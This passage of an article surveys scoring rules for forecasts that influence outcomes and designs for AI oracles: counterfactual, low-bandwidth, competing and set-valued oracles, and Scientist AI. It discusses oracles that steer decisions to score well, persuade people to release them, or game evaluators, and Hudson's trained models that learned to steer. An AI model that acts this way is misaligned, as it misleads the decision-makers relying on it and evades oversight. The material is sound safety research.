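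Unlike the inflation forecaster, who had to accept some inaccuracy to make the event more predictable, this forecaster can be fully accurate in the forecast that is scored. She can therefore always pick the project with the highest expected score for an honest report, however bad it is for the company. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) gives an extreme case in which the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes and another action leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under the paper's version of the quadratic rule, an honest forecast scores 1/m on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

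Paying for accuracy alone removes this reward but leaves the false forecast untested. Even if the company could run its chosen project several times, both reports in the table would have an expected penalty of zero, so a forecaster with a small outside interest in B would still lie.

Traders in markets have a different motive. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the organiser cancels the bets on actions that nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

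If she corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction. Her expected profit from an honest correction is twice the square of the correction's size, however predictable the outcome is, so she gains most by steering the company towards the action whose market forecast is furthest off.

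### The impossibility theorem

In the example with projects A and B, the forecast for the project taken is at least accurate. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee even this. Their second theorem covers rules that score only the forecast for the response that occurs. Suppose there are two chances, q₀ and q₁, and a false report p of the second one, such that

G(q₀) < S(p,q₁) < G(q₁)

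If a slightly false forecast p has a better expected score when the true probability is q₁ than an honest forecast has when it is q₀, then there is a forecast-invariant situation in which the best report is wrong about a response that can occur. For two outcomes, every smooth strictly proper rule meets this condition for some p, q₀ and q₁, because the expected score of an honest forecast, G, varies with the true probability. Under the quadratic rule, for example, an honest forecast of q₀ = 0.5 has an expected score of −0.25. Forecasting p = 0.4 when the true probability is q₁ = 0.25 has an expected score of −0.21, which is better than −0.25 but worse than the −0.19 for an honest forecast of q₁.

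The proof uses a decision-maker who chooses the response under which the event has probability q₁ only if the forecast for that response is exactly p. If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision-maker chooses the other response, and the forecaster's expected score is G(q₀). Reporting p instead gives an expected score of S(p,q₁), which is higher. The theorem also covers decision-makers who choose every response with some positive probability, because the proof can make the forecast's effect on the choice strong enough for misreporting to still score higher.

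An ordinary approval threshold has the same effect as that seemingly contrived decision-maker. Suppose a regulator approves a treatment only if the forecast recovery rate is at least 0.8. The true rate is 0.75 with the treatment and 0.5 without it. An honest forecast of 0.5 leads to rejection and an expected squared error of 0.25, while a false forecast of 0.8 leads to approval and an error of 0.19. Here the false forecast helps patients, but the scoring rule can reward a harmful one just as much. If the treatment lowered recovery from 0.5 to 0.25 and the regulator approved it only at forecasts of 0.2 or below, a forecast of 0.2 would also have an expected error of 0.19.

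The impossibility result of Oesterheld and colleagues holds even when the influence bound L is small, but only for three or more outcomes. Boeken and colleagues don't limit the influence. In their setting, a tiny change in the forecast can switch the response and make the event's overall chance jump, so no finite L applies and the exponential rules lose their guarantee. Their theorem therefore holds even for two outcomes. It rules out only a single rule that works for every way of responding to forecasts, so rules designed for a particular decision-maker may still be possible.

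### Paying for good decisions

If one decision-maker chooses the response and can measure how good the outcome is, she can align the forecaster's interests with her own by paying the forecaster a share of the result. Boeken and colleagues call this a utility score. Suppose the company pays the forecaster one point if its project succeeds. An honest forecaster then expects 0.5 points, and one who steers the company to B expects 0.25.

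However, her forecasts no longer need to be accurate. Forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B would also lead the company to choose A and earn her 0.5 points on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how much more a payment could elicit without distorting the recommendation. They prove that, for the recommended action, it can strictly reward honesty only about the expected utility. If the payment rewarded accuracy about anything else, the expert would sometimes recommend a worse action whose outcome was easier to predict.

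Apart from edge cases, the rules that work have the same form as proper scoring rules. If the expert reports an expected utility of m and believes it is u, her expected payment is

G(m) + g(m)(u − m)

where G is convex and its slope g is never negative. This keeps her from ever gaining when the decision-maker does worse. The quadratic rule with a one-point bonus for success, for which G(p) = p², meets the condition. An honest forecaster expects 0.25 if the company takes A and only 0.06 if it takes B, and she has to report A's chance exactly to get the full 0.25. A rule that treats success and failure alike can't do this, because its curve is lowest at one half. Hudson credits Othman and Sandholm with the general result that no symmetric rule works when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

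Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret these payments as selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Under the rule with G(p) = p², each share pays one point if the project succeeds, and the price of the next share is half the number she has already bought. She stops buying when the price reaches the project's chance of success. If that chance is 0.5, she buys one share for a total of 0.25, and the company can infer her forecast from the purchase. With several experts, the mechanism shouldn't let anyone sell shares short, because a short seller would profit if the project failed.

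Proper decision scoring rules can elicit only expected utility, which matters when there are more than two outcomes. For example, a project might return nothing, $1 million or $2 million to a company that values each extra dollar equally. The expert may think the chances are 10, 80 and 10 percent, or 40, 20 and 40 percent. The expected return is $1 million in both cases, so no proper decision scoring rule gives her a strict incentive to report which she believes.

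Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit when the decision-maker knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. They scale the utility and a strictly proper score to lie between 0 and 1, and pay the forecaster the utility plus Δ times the score for the action taken. If she steers the decision-maker to a worse action, she loses more than Δ from the utility term and gains at most Δ from the score term, so she has no reason to steer. The score term then makes her report the chances for the chosen action honestly.

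The choice of Δ matters. Suppose an outbreak costs a ministry 0.6 and distancing costs it 0.3. The chance of an outbreak is 0.5 without distancing and 0.1 with it. The expected cost is 0.30 without distancing and 0.36 with it, so the ministry should leave people alone. But an outbreak is easier to predict with distancing, where the variance is 0.09 instead of 0.25:

| Weight on the quadratic score | Gain in score from causing distancing | Loss of utility | Best for the forecaster |
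|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.06 | no distancing |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | distancing |

With the larger weight, she would report a 0.7 chance of an outbreak without distancing, and the ministry would impose it. The smaller weight avoids this but gives her little reason to be careful, since an error of ten percentage points lowers her expected score by only 0.0005. The ministry also has to know the gap between its options before it hears the forecast. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this requirement could be reasonable for high-risk, high-reward actions such as a risky operation.

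Chen and colleagues consider a decision-maker who asks for a recommendation without any forecasts. They show that a payment can make a single expert recommend the action she prefers if and only if a convex function can represent her preferences. This condition holds if she wants success to be as likely as possible. It fails for a football league that wants evenly matched games, because the league prefers a 0.5 chance of a home win to both 0.2 and 0.8, and a convex function can't be higher at 0.5 than at both of those points.

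None of these payments suits a traffic forecast, because thousands of drivers choose their own routes and there is no single decision-maker whose utility the forecaster could share.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a forecaster has a strict incentive to report honestly about every action only if each action has some chance of being taken. A decision-maker who wants such forecasts therefore can't always take the best action.

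Random choice alone isn't enough to make honesty the forecaster's best strategy. Suppose the company takes project A with a probability of 0.5 plus the difference between the two forecasts. If the forecaster is honest, it takes A 75 percent of the time. But under the quadratic rule, she maximizes her expected score by reporting about 0.453 for A and 0.328 for B. These false forecasts reduce the chance that the company takes A to 62.5 percent.

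A method that Chen and other colleagues proposed in 2011 corrects this by dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. A project that the company takes a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it does. On average, the forecast for each project therefore counts once, and the expected payment is

S(p₁,q₁) + S(p₂,q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the forecasts for the two projects and q₁ and q₂ their true chances. The probabilities of choosing each project have dropped out, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing them. With a strictly proper rule, the honest pair is the only best report. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems (2022)* applies decision markets to groups of learning agents that forecast the results of different actions.

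The company can take the worse project less often, but the payments then become more erratic. For an honest forecaster, the expected payment is −0.44 in every row:

| Chance of taking B | Overall chance of success | Score for B multiplied by | Standard deviation of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4375 | 4 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.4975 | 100 | 2.84 |

At 1 percent, the company's chance of success falls very little, but a forecaster who dislikes risk might refuse the job. The company must also carry out B when the lottery selects it, even though it has an honest forecast that A is better. Following the lottery is harder to defend when doing so leaves an epidemic unchecked. Hudson avoids the lottery by making forecasters compete.

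To divide by the probability, the person paying the forecaster must also know it. She knows it if she runs the lottery herself, but nobody knows exactly how likely a forecast was to send drivers down a particular road. She could estimate the probability from data, but Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether any estimate would give the right payment on average.

### When advice affects its own evaluation

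Advisers can also influence the judgment of whether their advice was good. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies this problem for paid advice that language models give or evaluate. For example, a contractor might propose a plan for moving a company's software to new servers, and a language model might later set the contractor's pay based on the contractor's own account of the work. The contractor could then earn more by writing a persuasive account than by doing good work.

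Della Penna proposes a separation called settlement factorization. The company may use the adviser's whole report to make its decision, but after that the report must not affect the result that determines her pay. Hidden tests of the finished software would satisfy this if the contractor couldn't alter them.

This separation isn't enough to ensure honesty. Della Penna shows that a strictly proper rule works if, in addition, the forecaster's report doesn't affect the probabilities of the scored result and she has no outside interest in the decision. The company choosing between A and B meets the separation requirement, since the forecaster can't falsify the project's success or failure. But her report changes the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25, so the scored result still depends on it. The company would need another remedy, such as random choice with weighted scores, or scoring her against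 a signal that it fixed before reading her report.

Della Penna bounds how much the incentive for honesty can weaken when the evaluation can't be fully isolated from the adviser's influence. Suppose the probability of any result differs by at most ε between the actual evaluation and a reference evaluation that she can't influence, and the result can change her payment by at most R. The advantage of honest advice then shrinks by at most 2Rε. If payments range from 0 to 100 and ε is 0.03, honest advice is sure to remain the best choice when its advantage under the reference evaluation is more than 6.

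The factor of two is necessary. Suppose the right answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and an adviser earns 1 if the evaluator agrees with her. If the evaluator says yes with probability 0.5 + ε regardless of her report, she earns 2ε more on average by answering yes than by answering no. She only needs to know the evaluator's bias to gain this, and doesn't need to influence its answer.

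Higher pay doesn't solve this, because it raises the profit from exploiting the evaluator as much as the reward for honesty. Higher pay can outweigh an outside interest, such as a contractor's wish to win the job, but only if honest advice already has an advantage after the loss from leakage. Random audits help more directly by reducing ε. If the company uses the reference evaluation in 40 percent of cases, ε falls by 40 percent, as long as the adviser can't predict or influence which cases it audits.

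A company without a reference evaluation can create one by drawing a substitute report at random from a distribution fixed in advance and running the same evaluator on that report. Della Penna proves that the ε measured this way is at most twice the smallest value any reference could give. The paper proposes experiments to measure ε but reports none. The guarantee covers only one adviser acting alone, and an adviser with several accounts could use one to influence the evaluation of another.

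## What the results mean for the design of AI oracles

Researchers proposed oracles as a way to get useful work out of an AI system that nobody would trust to act. The developers would cut the system off from the world except for one output channel, and people would read its answers and take any action themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly sealed system affects the world through its answers. They assume a worst case in which at least one of the texts the system could write would get someone to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. A system that picks its output to maximise reward would then pick such a text.

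A proper scoring rule does not guarantee that an oracle will report honestly when people intend to act on its answers, which is usually why they consult it. Such a rule is appealing because it seems to reward only accuracy, so nobody has to write down human values for the system to pursue. Later proposals differ mainly in how they handle the response function f.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

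Armstrong and O'Rourke's first design is the counterfactual oracle. After the system has written its answer, a random draw occasionally triggers an erasure. Nobody then sees the answer, and an automated program waits for the event and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. If an erasure has probability e, and the event has probability b when nobody reads the answer, a report of p has an expected reward of

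e × S(p,b)

An answer that people read earns nothing, whatever it brings about, so the formula no longer contains the response function. The best report is b, for any number of outcomes and any strictly proper rule. A text that would persuade its readers to release the system also earns zero. Published answers still affect events, but the system gains nothing from how they affect them.

The oracle's report is honest by Chan's standard because it gives the chance without a forecast, but it usually isn't a fixed point. In the election example, the oracle would report 0.8, which is 11 points too high once published. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error in a small simulation. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the prediction. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70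 percent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. When it predicts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, publication raises the profit to 7.8. The only prediction that would have come true is 10.5.

For warnings, this kind of error can be welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. In the Covid example with a known threshold, every probability the forecaster could publish was wrong. Suppose the authorities in that example do nothing unless they see a forecast. The counterfactual oracle predicts an outbreak with certainty, the authorities impose distancing, and no outbreak follows. The forecast served its purpose, as long as its readers understood that it described what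 would happen if no one saw it.

The scheme is difficult to run. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 2,000 scored answers takes about 200,000 questions, and people go without the answers to 2,000 of them. They can't consult a second oracle in those cases, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Some questions also require an experiment. For example, if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to give the treatment even when the forecast has been erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses for planning. People then get all their answers, but there are no real erased cases to check the forecasts against.

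### Oracles that compete

Hudson's proposal lets the oracle's predictions influence outcomes but removes the incentive to exploit that influence. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. No single published forecast can be accurate, and the one with the best expected score is exactly 70 percent, which denies these patients the extra care. Conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, don't help if only one oracle makes them. Under the quadratic rule, an honest pair of forecasts leads to extra care and an expected squared error of 0.16. If the oracle instead reports that extra care would raise the risk to 95 percent, the unit withholds it and the expected squared error falls to 0.09.

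Hudson's mechanism uses two or more oracles and rewards each with its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker takes the action that receives the most favourable forecast from any oracle. If two oracles both make the false claim about extra care, each gets zero. If one switches to the honest forecast of 20 percent, the unit provides the care. The honest oracle's expected error is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.72, so the honest oracle gains 0.56. Two honest oracles gain nothing by steering towards a more predictable outcome, because it would help both equally. Hudson proves that if all the oracles know the true chances, the decision-maker takes her preferred action in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rewards of this form can achieve that.

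The function f is now constant under each action, provided the description of the action leaves nothing for the forecast to influence. Hudson gives an example of a description that is too coarse, in which a diner asks which restaurant she will enjoy most without specifying a dish. An oracle could predict that she won't enjoy her meal, which would lead her to order something cheap. Finer descriptions mean many more actions, but the decision-maker can search them by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining actions with the other, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons.

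Forecasts for the actions she doesn't take are less reliable, because an oracle loses nothing by getting them moderately wrong. Under a rule from Hudson, she takes any action that the oracles disagree about, which makes honesty strictly best for every action. But if the forecasts contain even slight noise, she ends up choosing actions more or less at random. The zero-sum payment also doesn't protect against two copies of one model that share an outside interest. Both could make the same false claim, and each would still earn zero, the same as if they had been honest.

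Hudson tested the mechanism in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that describe the situation. A neural network with random weights supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences tended to choose actions whose forecast outcomes she preferred. Hudson deliberately let the training gradient run through the effect of a forecast on the decision-maker's choice, so training rewarded forecasts that steered that choice.

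A model trained this way without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and around the same time the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. Models that competed with a copy of themselves improved on both measures of accuracy, and her utility kept rising. A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Hudson made two slightly different forecasts from the same model by randomly switching off parts of the network, and had them compete. This removed the steering faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it. The main results held when Hudson replaced the logarithmic rule with the quadratic rule and when more than two models competed.

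These are good results for the mechanism, but they provide little evidence about how often steering would arise in ordinary training, which has no gradient through the decision-maker's choice.

### Answers that are sets of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, doesn't regard the influence of forecasts as a fault, since people consult an oracle in order to act on the answer. Heitzig therefore rejects the counterfactual question, because its answer describes a world that the person asking knows she will no longer be in once she has read it.

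Heitzig worries about the choice between several true answers. Suppose a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if the oracle gave it. A capable system might learn to exploit any rule for picking one of them, so Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities instead, and fixes in advance which set it must report.

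Write f(C) for the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) for the chance if it declines to answer. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

A reader who hears C may narrow it to any subset C′ and act on that. C is consistent if every chance that could result lies in C and every number in C would result from some C′. The empty set is a subset of every C and represents ignoring the forecast, so a consistent answer always contains the chance without a forecast. If that chance is 0.4, the single number 0.1 is inconsistent even though it would come true if believed, because a reader who ignored it would bring about 0.4.

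The oracle reports the smallest consistent set. To build it, we start with nothing and add f(∅), which is 0.4. We then add the chance that follows an announcement of 0.4, which is 0.31 in Heitzig's example, then the chance that follows each set we can make from those two numbers, and so on. The set can only grow, and the Knaster-Tarski theorem on order-preserving maps guarantees that a smallest consistent set exists. If f is continuous and we also include the limits of the numbers we have added, the steps converge to the smallest consistent set that contains its own limits. When the question isn't performative, the set contains only the ordinary honest forecast.

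Heitzig gets a simpler answer by allowing only intervals and making two assumptions about people's reactions. The first is that a higher single-number forecast never lowers the chance of the event. The second is that announcing an interval never produces a chance outside the range of chances that its members would produce individually. The reported interval then runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. The bank example meets the first assumption between 0.1 and 0.9. If depositors' reactions also meet the second, the oracle reports "0.1 to 0.5" when the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.5, and "0.65 to 0.9" when that chance is 0.65.

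The founder's case is more complicated because Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles her and moves the outcome back towards 0.4, which breaks the second condition. The smallest consistent set in her case contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would come true as single-number forecasts. A variant that must include every single-number forecast that would come true gives 0.10 to 0.90, which doesn't distinguish between those forecasts and gives the founder very little information.

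The design leaves f unchanged, and the report is correct but can be too vague to use. People still react to the announced set, and their reaction can still be bad. The harder problem is that the oracle has to estimate f for every set it might announce. Only the estimate for the set it does announce can be checked against a real outcome, so nothing corrects the others. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Because these estimates determine the answer, a system with something to gain could manipulate the answer by distorting them.

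### Asking only where every true answer is acceptable

People could also avoid questions that have more than one true answer. A comment under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that an oracle is probably safer when there is a unique fixed point, because self-fulfilling prophecies are then less of a worry. This restriction changes neither f nor the oracle's incentives. The charity example had only one fixed point, 0.8, and the best-scoring report was still zero. The restriction therefore needs to be combined with training that treats the outcome as fixed, as Treutlein and Hudson propose, or with some other reason to expect the oracle to report a fixed point. The main drawback is that people have to give up some questions, which probably include many about bank runs and currency crises.

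Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the answers as well. It can only choose from a short list that people have checked beforehand, so it can't write a text that persuades someone to release it. But people do read its answer, and their reactions can still make the answer come true. They write that the worst questions for it are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. For example, if it names the stock that will rise most this week, people may buy that stock and push its price up. The good questions are those where the best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

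Short answers can also combine into a longer one that may not be safe. Suppose messages of 5 bits are safe, which lets an oracle choose from 32 answers. Someone with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits and might ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the two halves together could form a message that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

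Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, hold instead that someone should openly make the choice between true answers. Their design, the Scientist AI, trains a predictor on a fixed collection of data. Training may not depend in any way on the effects the predictor's answers would have once people read them. Developers therefore may not use errors measured after release to choose between saved versions of the model.

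The predictor learns to answer questions of the form "what would the chance be if the system released the answer q?" A separate program then looks for a fixed point. If it finds several, it picks one by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If it finds none, it can release the number that comes closest to being one. In the bank example, this program could publish 0.1, and it would record that it did so because a bank run is harmful.

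Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that the probability of getting one is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C stays small because training never rewards effects on the world. They give plausibility arguments for both claims but no measured values. The design also lacks a finished method for its first step, turning ordinary text into statements marked either as facts or as things somebody said. The proof does not cover misuse or honest mistakes.

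### How developers train forecasters now

Some language models are already trained directly on proper scores, most of them using past events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 automatically generated ones. The reward was the negative squared error. Each prompt contained only news from before the forecast date, and the model saw each question once, in chronological order.

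*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for its own evidence in an archive that hides every article published after the forecast date. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five strictly proper rules as rewards. Unlike these two papers, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on events that hadn't happened yet.

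| Study | Training questions | Outcomes | Squared error before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 110,000 | settled | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026), quadratic reward | 7,076 | settled | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events, several dates each | settled | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Han and colleagues | 500 a day for 8 days | live | – | lower for all three models |

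The rows use different test questions, so they aren't comparable. AlphaBet's figures are higher partly because they sum the errors over all possible answers to a question. The 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question. It is better than the 0.202 that OpenAI's o1 scored on the same test, but worse than the 0.151 for Polymarket prices.

For settled events f is constant, so a proper reward should make honest reporting optimal, but the training method can still favour dishonest reports. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that with large groups, this division moves the reported probabilities towards values proportional to q_k/σ_k instead of q_k,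 where q_k is the true probability of outcome k and σ_k is the standard deviation of the group's scores if k occurs.

For a yes/no question scored with the quadratic rule, the spread is proportional to 1 − p when the event happens and to p when it doesn't, provided the sampled reports lie close to p. Dividing by the spread therefore pushes a model that honestly reports 0.8 toward 0.94, and once it reports 0.94, toward 0.98. Turtel and colleagues had seen this kind of overconfidence in 2025. With the division, 39.3 percent of their model's forecasts were within ten points of 0 or 1, compared with 7.9 percent without it. This is an ordinary error in the training signal rather than steering, since the events were already over, and leaving out the division fixes it.

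### If people read the forecasts

FutureWorld is the closest of these projects to the situation the theory describes. Every evening its software generated questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. It looked up the answers about 24 hours later and discarded the questions that had no answer available by then, which were over a third of the total. Han and colleagues stored the forecasts for training and describe no readers who might have acted on them, so f was still constant for practical purposes, even though the forecasts were about real future events.

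Suppose a developer trained the same way on forecasts that millions of people read. Then f would no longer be constant, and whether training rewarded steering would depend on which reports the software compared. Take the inflation example with an influence of 0.3, and a model that sometimes reports 0.7, the honest forecast, and sometimes 0.85:

| Published report | True chance | Expected squared error of 0.7 | Expected squared error of 0.85 |
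|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.233 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.192 | 0.201 |

If the model makes one report per event, training compares errors across the two rows and favours 0.85, as in the earlier policy-gradient example. But GRPO samples several reports for the same question. If the developer publishes one of them and scores them all against the outcome that follows, training compares errors within a row, and 0.7 has the lower error in both rows. Publishing 0.85 makes inflation more predictable, but that also lowers the error of the unpublished report of 0.7.

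Subtracting the group's average gives the same payment as Hudson's competition, apart from a constant factor. Hudson thinks an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, but GRPO without the division may be close to an exception. If the developer publishes each report equally often, the honest report wins this comparison on average in the drift model whenever the influence is below 1. This result was calculated from a simple model, and none of the four studies tested it.

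The protection would also be easy to lose. Turtel and colleagues got their best results in 2025 with a method called ReMax, which they describe as subtracting a learned estimate of the score instead of the group's average. An estimate made before the event can't rise when a published forecast makes the event easier to predict, so the model is again rewarded for steering events. Choosing between published models by their scores would also restore this reward.

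### Objections from how models behave

The results about best-scoring reports describe a forecaster that maximises its expected score, and a trained model need not do that. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 comparison of five scoring rules is good evidence of this. They used the same starting model, data and number of training steps each time, and honest reporting maximised the expected score under every rule. But the model trained on the logarithmic rule had an average calibration error of 4.3 percentage points, while the one trained on a rule that puts most weight on forecasts near one half had an error of 9.5 points, compared with 11.0 for the untrained model. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences may be due to chance, but this one is large. If 200 training steps don't bring a model to the best report when f is constant, we shouldn't expect the formulas to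 predict its exact misreport when f isn't constant.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the model had to name an answer and state its confidence. When the quadratic rule was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 percent of samples, apparently because a correct guess with low confidence earned so little. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4 percent.

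The objection weakens the case for alarm, but also means that a proper reward doesn't guarantee an honest model. Hudson lists ways in which a model could come to steer events even if no training gradient passed through its influence on them. In one, the model learns to search over possible reports and chooses between them by comparing their expected scores. Training on questions whose outcomes are already settled wouldn't reveal this.

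*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for this. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A tendency to predict simple experiments would be a warning sign, especially if it disappeared when the researchers told the model they would ignore its answer. Of the models in the studies discussed here, only Hudson's clearly learned to steer outcomes, and Hudson had built the incentive into their training.

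The other main objection is that honest forecasts can still steer events, as in the bank example. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients a model predicts will die, more of those patients die and the model looks accurate.

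Heitzig would take the choice between true forecasts away from the oracle, while Bengio and colleagues would have people set the criteria for that choice. Both proposals have a drawback in the bank example. If the chance without a forecast is 0.65, Heitzig's rule can make the oracle announce "0.65 to 0.9" and frighten depositors, even though a forecast of 0.1 would also have come true. An audited program would publish 0.1 and probably save the bank. But its criteria are public, so depositors would know that the criteria favor calm forecasts and might trust such a forecast less. They would then respond differently, and 0.1 might no longer be true.
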